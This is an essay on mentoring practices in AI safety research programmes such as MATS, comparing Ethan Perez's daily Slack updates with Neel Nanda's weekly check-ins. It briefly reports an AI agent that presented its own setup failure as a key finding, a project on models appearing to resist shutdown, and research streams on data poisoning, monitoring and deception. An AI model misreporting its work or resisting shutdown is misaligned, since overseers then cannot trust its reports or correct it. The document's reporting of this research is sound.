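# Daily updates and regular check-ins in mentoring AI safety researchers

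## How mentored AI safety projects run, and why problems stay hidden between meetings

Many people enter AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through a short project in which an experienced researcher (the *mentor*) guides a junior one (the *mentee*). Mentors often have a full-time job and can give each project an hour or two a week. The mentee works on it every day, may be new to research, and makes dozens of decisions a week that the mentor never sees. Some of those decisions will be wrong, and how soon anyone finds out depends a good deal on how often the two talk, what the mentee writes down between meetings, and who else looks at the work.

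MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley and London, follows this pattern. It pairs junior researchers with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, was planned for 120 mentees and 100 mentors. The programme calls its mentees *scholars* or, more recently, *fellows*. Each joins a *stream*, which is one mentor or a group of mentors with their own research area and working style. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks.

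According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety. Scholars work 40 hours a week and should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent messages on Slack. Over 12 weeks, that is 480 hours of work and at least 12 hours of conversation with the mentor, who is best placed to correct it.

Some scholars probably get less meeting time. *What I like about MATS and research management*, a blog post about working at the programme, gives the default as 30 minutes a week. Two biosecurity streams in MATS's autumn 2026 listing offer 30 to 60 minutes.

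An hour a week is fairly normal by academic standards. When Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students, about half reported spending less than an hour a week with their supervisors. Some 69% of that group were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, against around 82% of the students who had more time. The gap doesn't show how much the extra time helps, because satisfaction doesn't measure research quality and supervisors who make time may also be better in other ways. PhDs and MATS projects differ more in length than in supervision time. A doctoral student has years to make up for a lost month, whereas a month is a third of the MATS programme.

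Research doesn't fill the whole 12 weeks. Scholars usually settle on a project with their mentor during the early weeks (MATS, 2026), then write a research plan and finish with a poster at a symposium. In one large group of streams, they try out projects for about a week and start on an assigned one in week two. A scholar who then follows a bad idea for two weeks has used nearly a fifth of the remaining time.

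### What a mentor contributes

Mentors mostly contribute judgement. A newcomer seldom knows which questions are both worth answering and answerable in three months, so many mentors propose a list of projects or set the direction themselves. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher whose project norms are based on daily Slack messages, writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that he often sets the direction for first-time researchers and judges them more on how well they carry it out.

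The next step is choosing experiments. Neel Nanda is an interpretability researcher (he studies the inner workings of AI models) whose MATS stream relies on one long weekly conversation with each pair of scholars. He counts better prioritisation among the main things he adds as a mentor, and says in *My Research Process* (2025) that prioritisation often separates a great project from a failed one. Researchers call the underlying skill *research taste*, the judgement needed to choose good problems and experiments and to know when to abandon a direction. It takes years to acquire, but a mentee can rely on the mentor's judgement in the meantime.

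A mentor also criticises results, mainly by thinking of explanations the mentee has not considered, and says when to change direction. Recommending a change is easier for someone who has not spent three weeks on the code.

Nanda points out that mentees know far more about their particular problem than the mentor does, sometimes enough to make better decisions than a very senior researcher. Even a mentor with good judgement may give advice that is sound in general but wrong for the project if they do not know what the mentee has done in the past few days.

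### What the mentor does not hear about

Mentees may fail to mention a problem because they have not noticed it, most plainly when an experiment is flawed. Nanda writes that "insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside"; it feels like ordinary research. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless for this reason, and he often dismisses a paper because its authors never tested a simple, boring explanation. His estimate is only an impression, but if published researchers miss such explanations, a beginner is unlikely to do better alone. Asking "is anything wrong?" will not help much, since the mentee would sincerely answer no.

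Dead ends are also hard to see because they look like slow progress, where one more fix might make the method work. Nanda calls weeks or months spent on a failed direction one of the largest possible wastes of time. He observes that a better idea is often easy to find once somebody stops to look, but that by default nothing prompts a researcher to stop.

Needless work is a less dramatic problem and perhaps a more common one. A mentee might spend four days cleaning a dataset when a sample of 300 examples would have answered the question. The mentee doesn't report this because nothing has gone wrong. Perez wants frequent messages partly because, without them, the weekly meeting is more or less his only chance to save a mentee time, and by then the mentee has already done the work.

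Mentees also keep quiet about some problems they know they have. Perez invites collaborators to book time with him whenever they like and says he has basically never had to tell anyone they were booking too much. The problem is usually that they book too few meetings. One of his mentees agreed in a comment on the post and said collaborators have historically underrated how much it helps to overcommunicate with him.

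In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil describe people's reluctance to report that their project is in trouble, called the "mum effect", as a recognised contributor to project failure. The paper is about outsourced IT work, where an outside vendor might be at fault, so the parallel with a research mentee is loose. But MATS scholars have their own reason to look competent. They can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and according to MATS they need their mentor's endorsement to be accepted. A scholar who admits to having been stuck for days is therefore telling the person whose endorsement they would need. It is not known how many scholars hold back for this reason.

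A mentee who is embarrassed to report problems needs a routine in which doing so is normal and easy. That routine will not expose bugs the mentee has not noticed, so someone experienced also has to look at the actual plots and data.

### The schedules that mentors publish

Mentors can choose from a few arrangements. A *check-in* is a scheduled conversation in which the mentee reports progress and gets advice. A *daily update* is a short written message after each day of work, in which the mentee says what they did, what they will do next and what is in the way. Anything in the way is called a *blocker*, such as a broken script, a missing account or doubt about what to do next. A *results doc*, or research log, is a shared document to which the mentee adds plots, numbers and observations as experiments finish. Some contact happens without the mentor. Project members may hold stand-ups, where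 they briefly tell each other what they are doing, and a scholar may meet with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who follows the scholar's progress.

Several summer 2026 streams described their arrangements in the listing that MATS published for applicants:

| Stream | Kind of work | Scheduled meetings | Other contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | Experiments on data poisoning and on monitoring models' reasoning | 1 hour a week, going through the research log | Daily Slack updates encouraged; replies to questions typically within 2 days |
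| Defensive cybersecurity | Building realistic benchmarks | 1 hour a week | Replies within a day |
| Arthur Conmy | Testing interpretability techniques on safety problems | 1 hour a week, in a group | Fairly frequent unscheduled meetings with scholars |
| "Megastream" of mentors from several organisations | Experiments on language models | Weekly project meeting | Daily stand-ups without the mentor on some projects |
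| Agent foundations | Mathematics and philosophy of when people can justifiably trust AI | 1 hour a week alone, plus a 2-hour group meeting | Structure open to discussion |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Mathematical explanation of how neural networks behave | At least 1 hour a week; 2 to 3 hours not uncommon | Work in ARC's offices; about a quarter of the time spent collaborating or learning about others' research |

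Team Shard, a stream under Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, puts more weight on spending time together. The team's page lists a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes between Turner and each scholar, a weekly in-person team lunch, and sporadic meetings with Cloud. For summer 2026, Turner and Cloud promised each scholar separate 45-minute weekly meetings with both of them in *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*. They contrasted this with "a half-hour call with a remote mentor once a week", which they evidently expect applicants to find elsewhere. The comparison comes from an advertisement, but the half-hour figure matches the blog post on research management.

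The two theoretical streams in the table have more hours of conversation than the experimental ones. Agent foundations schedules three a week and ARC often reaches two or three, while the experimental streams mostly keep to one and rely on writing or unscheduled calls for the rest. The nature of the work may explain some of this. An experimenter on language models can produce several results in a day, each affecting what to run next, and these are easy to share over Slack as a plot with two sentences of comment. Someone trying to find the right assumptions for a theorem may have nothing to plot for two weeks. No experiment will show that the argument is faulty, so another mathematician has to follow it step by step, which takes a long conversation at a whiteboard more than a daily message.

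Speed also varies among experimental fields. Nanda considers the short wait between idea and result a big advantage of interpretability over other kinds of machine learning. When a training run takes three days, a researcher may have little to add in the second day's update.

I would not draw strong conclusions from six listings, though, and mentors' habits and circumstances differ as much as their subjects do. ARC's scholars sit in the same office as their mentors, which makes a second hour easy to arrange. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 MATS listing meets the scholar for 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday, gives high-level guidance and explicitly rules out debugging code. The mentor should notice a poor choice of question within days at those meetings, but could miss a coding error in all of them unless somebody else reads the code.

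### How long a problem goes unnoticed: an illustration

A little arithmetic shows what frequency can buy. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration; nobody measured them on real projects.

Suppose that a mentee reports to the mentor every *T* working days, and that each report reveals a given problem with probability *p*. Suppose also that problems arise at random times, and that every report is an independent chance to notice. On average the next report is then *T*/2 days away. The mentor needs 1/*p* reports on average to spot the problem, which means 1/*p* − 1 further intervals of *T* days after the first report. Adding the two waits gives

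average delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

Suppose the mentor sees the results and asks questions at a weekly meeting (*T* = 5), so that *p* is 0.9. The average delay is then about 3.1 working days. A daily update (*T* = 1) is only a few lines that the mentor skims, but with *p* at 0.5 the delay is 1.5 days. Daily updates alone give a shorter delay than the weekly meeting as long as their *p* exceeds about 0.28. At 0.2, the delay rises to 4.5 days. Two evenly spaced meetings a week, each as thorough as the weekly one, would also reduce the delay to about 1.5 days, but would double the time spent in meetings.

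Few mentors would drop the meeting. If they add daily updates to it, the same assumptions give a delay of roughly 1.2 days when each update has a 50% chance of revealing the problem, and about 2 days when the chance is 20%. So even updates that usually miss the problem save about a day per problem, if the mentor reads them promptly.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Problems do not arise evenly through the week. A mentee who misunderstood the plan goes wrong straight after the meeting, when the next one is a week away. The average delay for such problems is *T*/*p*, or 5.6 days with weekly meetings and 2 days with daily updates, so the formula understates the case for frequent contact when they occur.

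The independence assumption errs in the opposite direction, and more seriously. A mentee who leaves a detout out of Monday's update because it seems unimportant will leave it out on Tuesday as well. If half of all problems are easy to spot in a daily update (*p* = 0.9) and half are nearly invisible there (*p* = 0.1), the average *p* is still 0.5, but the average delay rises to 5.1 days, longer than with the weekly meeting alone. Almost all of that delay comes from the nearly invisible problems, which take an average of 9.5 days to surface. More updates of the same kind do little to reveal them. The mentor needs to see something the mentee did not think to mention, such as the raw outputs or the plot itself.

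## Ethan Perez's project norms: daily Slack updates, shared results and a weekly meeting

Ethan Perez supervises many projects while doing his own research at Anthropic. In February 2024, he published his default norms for projects outside the company near the end of *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a post he has since revised. He wrote them for junior collaborators doing highly experimental work on language models. He can't follow every project closely, so he asks mentees to write a short update each day and reads what he has time for.

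Each project has one Slack channel. Everything relevant to the project goes there so that all members know what the others are doing. Only urgent or private matters go to Perez as direct messages. After every full day of work, the mentee posts an update under the headings Last, Next and Blockers.

Perez explicitly includes fear, uncertainty and doubt among the blockers, so a mentee who has begun to suspect that the whole experiment is pointless can mention it in a routine daily update, without having to treat it as an emergency.

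An update should also include the details a reader needs to understand the result. Perez often forgets the specifics of an experiment between discussions, and other readers may never have heard them. He points out that one or two missing details can make a result impossible to interpret, and that he may not see the clarification for 12 hours or more.

The project group meets with Perez once a week. Mentees also book a one-to-one with him every four weeks, even if they have nothing to discuss, because he wants unstructured time for problems that neither of them has thought to ask about or that nobody would raise in a group. He thinks that, besides booking extra calls with him, full-time mentees should meet with other collaborators without him at least once a week.

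### What he gets from updates he does not answer

Perez warns that he may miss messages or take one to seven days to respond. The next weekly meeting may happen before he replies, so the channel is a poor way to get questions answered. He uses it mainly to spot problems, and most updates need no reply. Skimming an update takes little time, and it may show him that a mentee is working on something unnecessary or is more stuck than he expected. He can then help or suggest dropping the task.

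But the mentee can't tell whether Perez's silence means that he approves or that he hasn't looked. A two-day wait for a reply would also cancel the time saved in the earlier illustration, where daily updates alone revealed a problem about 1.6 working days sooner than a weekly meeting did. Perez recommends that a mentee who needs an answer tag him or book a call.

The update below is invented. The mentee is studying whether a language model's written reasoning discloses that the model followed a hint inserted into the question.

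> **Last:** I ran 300 multiple-choice questions, each with an added line saying a professor favours a particular wrong answer. The model switched to that answer on 120 of them and mentioned the hint in 30 of those (25%). I counted the 54 replies with no final answer as not switching.
>
> **Next:** I'll extend the code to four more datasets (about three days), then rerun everything.
>
> **Blockers:** None really, but I'm slightly worried that searching for the word "professor" misses some mentions of the hint.

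A mentor with a minute to spare would probably focus on the 54 missing answers, which make up 18% of the sample. A length limit likely cut the model off mid-reasoning. Leaving these answers out raises the switching rate from 40% to 49%. If the limit is the cause, the missing replies are also the longest ones and may be the ones that discuss the hint, so the 25% is doubtful too. Raising the limit and rerunning the experiment might take one night.

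The worry about the word search matters more than the mentee thinks, because a model can write "the suggested answer" and never mention a professor. Reading 20 of the 90 replies in which the search found nothing would take less than an hour and show whether the headline number is meaningful. The mentee should do this before spending three days on new datasets.

The mentor would miss other faults. The mentee doesn't say whether they first ran the questions without the hint. If they didn't, "switched" only means "chose the hinted answer", and the model might have chosen some of those answers anyway. The mentor can ask, but that would take another day. If a bug left the hint out of half the prompts, someone would have to read the prompts or the code to find it, because it wouldn't show in the update.

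### Results docs, slides and ranked next steps

Perez often starts a results doc when he begins running experiments. He keeps it as a record for himself, uses it in weekly meetings and shows it to other people. He doesn't think mentees need to spend much time polishing theirs.

Perez prefers slides for meetings. Mentees put the plots, tables and text they want to discuss into a slideshow, which saves searching for results during the call and keeps attention on the points where they want feedback. He finds slides much easier to follow than a spoken account or a text-heavy doc, but he expects supervisors to differ on this and accepts a doc of results as the next best option. In either format, he wants concrete results on the screen because supervisors then notice things they would miss in a general conversation.

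A drawback of slides is that the mentee chooses what goes on them, so a mentee who considers 54 missing answers a minor detail will leave them out. If each slide linked to the matching entry in the results doc, the mentor could check for omissions.

The mentee also sets the agenda, since Perez doesn't bring his own questions by default. He suggests spending five to ten minutes on it, or up to an hour when there is a lot to explain. He also suggests putting the most important points first, because groups tend to linger on whatever comes first.

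The agenda should include a list of possible next steps in order of priority. Supervisors know less about the project than the mentee does, so Perez thinks they find it easier to rank options than to invent them. In the hint experiment, a mentor who sees "add datasets, then check the word search" can immediately swap the two, while one who is asked "what should I do next?" has to reconstruct the whole study before answering. Mentees also get practice choosing experiments and feedback on their choices. Ideally, their proposals become better than Perez's own, and he only has to approve them each week.

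However, a mentor who is busy comparing three experiments on a ranked list may not ask whether the project is worth continuing. The one-to-one meeting every four weeks is probably a better place for that question.

### One experiment a night

Perez advises keeping experiments that are run often to about 16 hours each. A mentee can then start one in the evening, look at the results in the morning, and spend the day choosing and coding the next one to run that night. If a run takes too long, he suggests a smaller model, fewer examples or a simpler method. In an interview about how he selects projects, Perez said that he often gets from an idea to a result within a day himself. He may then write up the day's experiments and their motivation in a doc, and use other people's comments to decide whether to continue.

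Daily updates suit this schedule. If the mentee posts before starting the overnight run, a mentor who is online can still stop a bad one. A comment the next morning still arrives in time for the following experiment. Ten weeks of work include about 50 such cycles, and with only a weekly meeting the mentee chooses roughly four out of five experiments without advice.

John Hughes, a former MATS mentee who went on to work with Perez, wrote most of *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, which the two published in January 2025. Mentees now post their daily updates in a Slack channel for the whole cohort. Hughes and Perez say that this gives the mentor and the team context, helps mentees plan their next steps and keeps them accountable. Mentees get some of that benefit even if the mentor never opens the channel. Many of the projects also have daily stand-ups among close collaborators.

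Record-keeping also became more organised. Many projects in the cohort keep a database in Notion, a note-taking program, with one row per experiment that lists its name, tags, the people involved, the date of the last change and whether it has finished. Each row opens into a page where the team adds figures and thoughts as they work. The pages can be messy as long as close collaborators understand them, and the team goes back to them when preparing slides or writing the paper.

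Hughes and Perez also separate quick tests of an idea, which they call "de-risk mode", from longer projects that need expensive runs or complicated code. Perez spends about 75% of his time on quick tests, for which he and Hughes recommend discussing next steps often and skipping thorough code review. On longer projects they review the core code, because one bug can force a team to rerun days or weeks of work. A review could catch the bug that dropped half the hints, which the Slack update would not show.

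Nanda shared the post with his own mentees and commented that experiments in interpretability often take minutes or seconds. At that speed, one update may have to cover a dozen experiments, and the mentee decides which ones the mentor hears about.

### Reported outcomes

Most of the evidence for these norms comes from people who follow them. The collaborator who said that mentees book too few meetings was a fellow in Astra, another programme in which Perez mentors, and had worked with him for a few months. The comment supports communicating a lot with Perez but doesn't mention daily updates.

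Perez belongs to the "megastream", a large group of mentors for which MATS reports outcomes. The megastream begins with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. The person who pitched a project usually becomes its primary mentor, who makes the main decisions at key milestones and is the first person to ask for advice. Co-mentors join meetings as needed, and some are as involved as the primary mentor.

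According to MATS, megastream scholars often receive funding and further mentoring to finish their projects, which usually leads to a paper with the scholar as first or joint first author. Many later find long-term jobs in AI safety at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI.

These are good outcomes, but MATS gives no figures for them and was writing for applicants. Continued support is also common across the programme, where about 80% of the fellows in recent cohorts who applied for an extension got one. Megastream scholars work on projects that experienced researchers proposed, often have several mentors, share infrastructure and get to know people at the organisations that may later hire them. Any of this could explain the papers and the jobs, so the outcomes don't isolate the effect of daily updates. The stream's description doesn't mention daily written updates, so it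 isn't clear how many of these scholars post them.

### Costs and exceptions

If an update takes ten minutes to write, a mentee spends ten hours on them over 12 weeks, or about 2% of the working time. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, adding updates to a weekly meeting saves one or two days per problem, so they save more time than they take after a problem or two. The mentor has less time to spare. Skimming daily updates from five mentees, at two minutes each, takes 50 minutes a week, almost as long as another meeting. A mentor who has only an hour or two per project can keep up only by reading quickly, and will miss things as a result.

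Accountability can turn into pressure to have something to show every evening. A mentee may then run an experiment that yields a plot the same day instead of spending two days reading or thinking carefully. Perez tries to counter this by telling mentees that every experiment is a win if they learn from it, whether or not the method worked, and by warning them against unsustainable hours. But he also gives speed of implementation 45% of the weight in his criteria for a strong collaborator, so some mentees will feel hurried anyway. I suspect the pressure depends largely on whether a mentee would feel comfortable writing "thought about it all day and dropped the idea" under Last. In the interview, Perez called his heavily experimental style less relevant to more conceptual alignment research.

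An update the mentor doesn't read is still useful, because writing it makes the mentee plan the next day. Perez also encourages other project members to read and comment. But a mentee who gets no reaction for three weeks will probably start writing shorter and vaguer updates, which are less useful when the mentor does read them. Even an emoji from the mentor would show that they have read the update and have no objection.

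Frequent contact could also make a mentee dependent on the mentor. Perez doesn't want mentees to wait for permission. They write what they intend to do under "Next", and one of his criteria is that he would strongly endorse the decisions they make between meetings. He also advises them to learn to predict what their mentor would say about a result or a next step, so they should need the mentor less over time.

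The value of daily updates depends on the mentor's judgement. One critic, commenting on the interview, argued that Perez's way of choosing projects favours work that somebody else would probably have done anyway. Perez guessed that they disagreed partly about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. If the critic is right, daily updates would help a mentee finish an unimportant project sooner. The weekly meeting that Perez suggests holding with other collaborators offers some protection, because they may question a direction he likes.

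Perez doesn't insist on daily updates. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* he says mentees can post less often later in a project if daily posting gets too much, and that it is "not a huge deal" if they would rather not post at all. Researchers who have been first or joint first author on at least two papers can work more independently, and he is happy to rely on weekly meetings and occasional messages with senior people. All the norms are open to discussion.

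### When AI agents run the experiments

A reader of the post asked whether its advice still holds now that anyone with an AI agent can quickly run a batch of experiments. The reader thought speed had become less important and that the hard part was now keeping a sense of direction and recognising useful findings.

Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, largely support the reader. The group gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The mentee in the invented update made much the same mistake, and a supervisor who saw the raw numbers could have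 caught either mistake. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Newer models also fell short when Epoch tested them in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues had noted in October that output below that standard can be helpful, but that a human still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake.

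Epoch tested only a few tasks, and none were AI safety projects. But the models were weak at choosing experiments and questioning results, which are much of what a mentor contributes. Perez's advice on writing code quickly therefore matters less than it did in 2024, but his advice on getting quick feedback about what to run matters at least as much, since an agent can carry out five variants of a bad plan overnight.

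When AI agents run the experiments, reading the results takes up more of the mentee's day. In *tips on leveraging ai for empirical research*, a 2026 post, an experimenter who hands whole experiments to agents calls reviewing their work the biggest time sink. The experimenter wants one self-contained write-up per experiment, with the result first, then enough detail to understand the method, then the interpretation. Exploratory results get a brief check for major mistakes, and full verification can wait until something else depends on them.

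A mentee who works this way may have ten results to report by evening, which is more than a mentor will read. The mentee would do better to post the one or two that change the plan, link to the rest, and state which outputs they have read themselves. In the hint experiment, the mentor would learn more from a note that the mentee had read 20 of the 90 doubtful replies than from results from four extra datasets.

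## Neel Nanda's MATS stream: one long weekly check-in for each pair of scholars

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, meets each pair of his MATS scholars once a week for an hour and a half. He gives some support on Slack and expects the pair to run the project themselves between meetings. He hears from his scholars much less often than Perez hears from mentees who post every day. The stream runs twice a year, and *About Me* describes it as the main way Nanda currently mentors people.

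### Selection by doing research

Applicants do a research task before Nanda admits them. In his August 2025 call for applications, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose and send him a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. He looks for clear writing, good choice of problem, technical skill and scepticism, and ideally he wants to learn something new from the application. Applicants may use AI models freely, because he wants to know how well they would do with the tools they would have on the job. In a comment that appears in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, he said that his admissions depend heavily on this task and involve no interviews.

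About 32 applicants then got places in a paid five-week exploration phase, which ran online from the end of September. For the first three weeks they prepared part time by reading papers, going to talks and trying projects that lasted a few days with other participants. For the last two weeks they worked full time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda used mainly the sprint to choose about eight people for the research phase, a paid 12-week stay in Berkeley from January to March 2026 in which each pair writes a paper.

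*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same stages for the following round. About 32 people would again spend five weeks online in February and March, and about eight would stay on for 12 weeks from June to August 2026.

By the first weekly check-in, a scholar has spent 12 to 20 hours on one problem alone and around 80 on another with a partner, mostly without supervision. In a July 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he tries to select people who can do fairly well autonomously, an ability the sprint tests directly.

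### Who chooses the problem

Scholars have a good deal of freedom within an area that Nanda defines. Applicants may pick any interpretability problem, but he gives them a long list of suggestions and warns that he will be more excited about work that matches his interests, so those who badly want a place have a reason to choose from the list.

Nanda has become pessimistic about reverse-engineering models completely and now prefers to study their high-level behaviour or apply interpretability to safety problems. *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page for his stream, gives examples such as detecting deception, explaining why a model did something worrying, and stopping models from recognising that they are being tested. Scholars may look inside the model or simply read and edit its written reasoning, depending on the question.

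During the exploration phase, participants decide how to spend the preparation weeks. In the research phase, Nanda helps each pair choose a problem and decide whether to abandon it, while the pair plans its own day-to-day work. A scholar who arrives with a strong idea of their own can probably pursue it if Nanda finds it interesting, but someone set on completely reverse-engineering a small model would do better elsewhere.

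### Why an hour and a half can be enough

Nanda defends the arrangement by arguing that research taste, though slow to acquire, takes almost no time to use. Scholars spend most of their week writing and debugging code, which he couldn't do for them, but he may need only a minute to decide which of three experiments they should run.

Taste is slow to learn because the feedback is slow. In the interview, Nanda said that a researcher can tell within minutes or hours whether code works. It may take days or weeks to find out whether an experiment was well designed, weeks or months to judge a direction, and months to judge a whole project. He therefore advises newcomers to start with the skills that have faster feedback.

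One project Nanda supervised shows how a mentor's judgement might save time. It was about why AI models sometimes appear to protect themselves from shutdown. The project began with simple methods that need no access to the model's internals, and these worked well enough that nobody needed anything more elaborate. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if the hypothesis is that the model is confused, changing part of the prompt might make it less confused. A newcomer to interpretability might instead start by building tools to inspect the internals. A mentor can suggest the simpler test in a sentence, and a pair who had planned a month of work on the internals would get most of that month back.

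He also thinks that pressing scholars to give up on a failing direction is one of the most valuable things he does for them. An hour and a half leaves time to discuss whether to give up on a direction after the pair have gone through the week's results, while a half-hour meeting can easily be spent entirely on the latest plot.

When Nanda began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he also said he was pleasantly surprised by how time-efficient mentoring was. These are the mentor's own impressions, and he had no similar group of researchers working without check-ins to compare with.

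A longer weekly meeting exposes ordinary problems only slightly sooner. In the earlier illustration, a problem came to light after 3.1 working days on average with a weekly meeting. A meeting that missed nothing would cut this only to 2.5, since a mistake made on Tuesday would still go unnoticed until the next meeting. Length matters more when a flaw is hard to see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hurried half-hour meeting has a 30% chance of exposing a subtle flaw and a long one has a 60% chance. The same formula gives an average delay of about 14 working days with the short meeting and about six with the long one.

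### Learning to predict the mentor

Nanda wants scholars to learn some of his taste as well as use it. He advises mentees to list their questions before each meeting and write down what they expect the mentor to say. They then ask the questions, compare the answers with their predictions, and discuss any differences. When the mentor suggests something unexpected, the mentee should ask where the idea came from. Nanda also recommends that mentees explain the mentor's points back in their own words, and score research ideas out of ten before looking at the mentor's scores.

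This exercise is appealing because it gives scholars a lot of feedback. After 12 weeks, a scholar who predicts the answers to five questions a week has compared 60 predictions with the answers. In that time they might see the outcome of one project, and they couldn't easily tell whether its success came from good choices or luck.

However, the scholars are learning how Nanda would answer, which is useful only as far as he is right. He warns that many mentors have poor research taste, or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. A mentee could learn to predict such a mentor perfectly without getting better at research. Asking for the reasons behind an answer offers some protection, because the mentee can check them against the evidence.

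### The six days between check-ins

Scholars have to catch most of their own mistakes during the week. Nanda suggests they ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and consider a different tool if not. For open-ended exploration, he advises testing one small hypothesis at a time and stepping back within a week or so. The self-check has some of the value of a daily update, but nobody notices if a tired scholar skips it or answers too generously.

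Two scholars who share a project have to explain their plans to each other, so one may object to an experiment before the other has spent two days on it. But they can also become attached to the same bad idea, and then they will sound more convincing at the check-in than either would alone.

The weekly check-in is weakest at catching coding errors. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read his scholars' code and just hopes "it's not full of bugs". He may notice a bug in the meeting if it produces an odd plot, but probably won't if the plot looks as expected. The partners can read each other's code without taking any of the mentor's time, though they would need to do so regularly.

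Scholars can also ask an AI model for criticism between meetings. Because models tend to flatter the user, Nanda recommends telling the model that somebody else wrote the work and wants brutally honest comments. He accepts that it may then report flaws that aren't there, because he prefers too many objections to too few. Epoch AI found in its tests that models had weak judgement, so this is likely to work better for finding a faulty control or a coding error than for deciding whether a project deserves another month.

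### What scholars put up with

Nanda warns applicants that competition for places makes the exploration phase very stressful for some people, although participants are generally friendly and cooperative. The phase has little structure because he is one person with more than 30 participants. Some people thrive on this and others do poorly. Most events take place between 5pm and 8pm UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. People with full-time jobs may also struggle to find the time.

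Former scholars have told Nanda that he is good at finding holes in their arguments, generating ideas and keeping them motivated, but that he expects independence and can be fairly blunt. Bluntness saves time when meetings are weekly, because a scholar who mistakes a serious objection for a passing remark may ignore it until the next meeting. But it could also make an anxious scholar less willing to bring up a failure. A scholar who leaves a weekly meeting discouraged also has fewer chances to recover than one who exchanges messages with a mentor daily.

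About three quarters of the people in the five-week exploration phase don't advance. Even so, Nanda says the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, though participants could only guess at the value of an alternative they never tried. In MATS 8.0, the cohort under way when he published the August 2025 call, five people who did only the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it. Participants can also apply again.

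### Mentor hours per paper

Nanda meets four pairs for 1.5 hours each, all in one evening a week. This takes six hours a week, or 72 hours over 12 weeks. If each pair writes one paper, he spends 18 hours in meetings per paper. The two scholars in a pair together work 960 hours at the programme's standard 40 hours a week, or about 53 hours for every hour they meet with him.

Much of the time Nanda saves comes from meeting scholars in pairs. Both scholars attend the full 90-minute check-in, so he spends 45 minutes a week per scholar, less than the hour that many MATS mentors offer.

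The 18 hours don't include the time Nanda spends judging applications and about 16 sprint projects per round, or answering messages on Slack. If he spent only an hour on each sprint project, that would add four hours to each of the four papers. Extensions could add far more. In his August 2025 call, Nanda mentions optional extensions of 3 to 12 months, in which scholars finish their paper and sometimes publish a second. Another 12 weeks of check-ins at the same rate would bring the total to 36 hours per pair, and a full-year extension would bring it to 96, perhaps for two papers.

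Extensions also increase the number of scholars Nanda mentors at once. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, he had about 16 instead of eight, because he isn't very good at getting people to move on. If he had met all of them in pairs for a full check-in, the meetings would have taken 12 hours a week.

Other senior researchers contribute too. Josh Engels, a former scholar who now works on Nanda's team, lists a write-up from the stream's early 2026 cohort with scholars Daria Ivanova and Riya Tyagi as joint first authors, and himself and Nanda as the other two authors. The 18 hours don't include any time Engels spent on the project.

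In 2023, Nanda told The Inside View that he was mentoring nine people, checked in with them weekly and spent about two hours a week on each project. He called himself fairly, but not incredibly, hands-off. At that rate, a 12-week project takes 24 hours of his time. The two hours may include work outside the meetings, so we can't conclude that he now spends a quarter less time on each project. His interviewer had heard that one-hour calls with Nanda tended to last two hours.

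Nanda credited his capacity partly to being very extroverted, which lets him enjoy talking through projects in the evening after a day's work. A mentor who finds such conversations tiring might manage only two pairs on the same schedule instead of four.

### His scholars' record

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. In 2026, MATS said he had worked with about 60 scholars, about 50 of whom had finished. It gave no newer count of papers or jobs.

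Fifty people make 25 pairs, so 30 papers is slightly more than one per pair, which roughly fits the assumption behind the 18 hours. Nanda writes in one place that all recent scholars have published their paper at a top machine learning venue as joint first authors, but in a footnote he writes that almost all have, and that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

This looks better than the record of MATS as a whole, as far as the two can be compared. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of scholars in that extension published results in some form, and that conferences accepted 57% of those, or about 43% of the scholars. But the extension covered many streams, some in fields where a conference paper is a less natural product, and the survey took place only about five months after the extension ended.

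The jobs are harder to credit to Nanda's methods. MATS says 75% of all its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Nanda also hired some of his alumni himself. Arthur Conmy, one of the seven at frontier companies, leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. Hiring former scholars shows that Nanda thinks well of their work, but he presumably already did when he admitted them.

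### How much selection could explain

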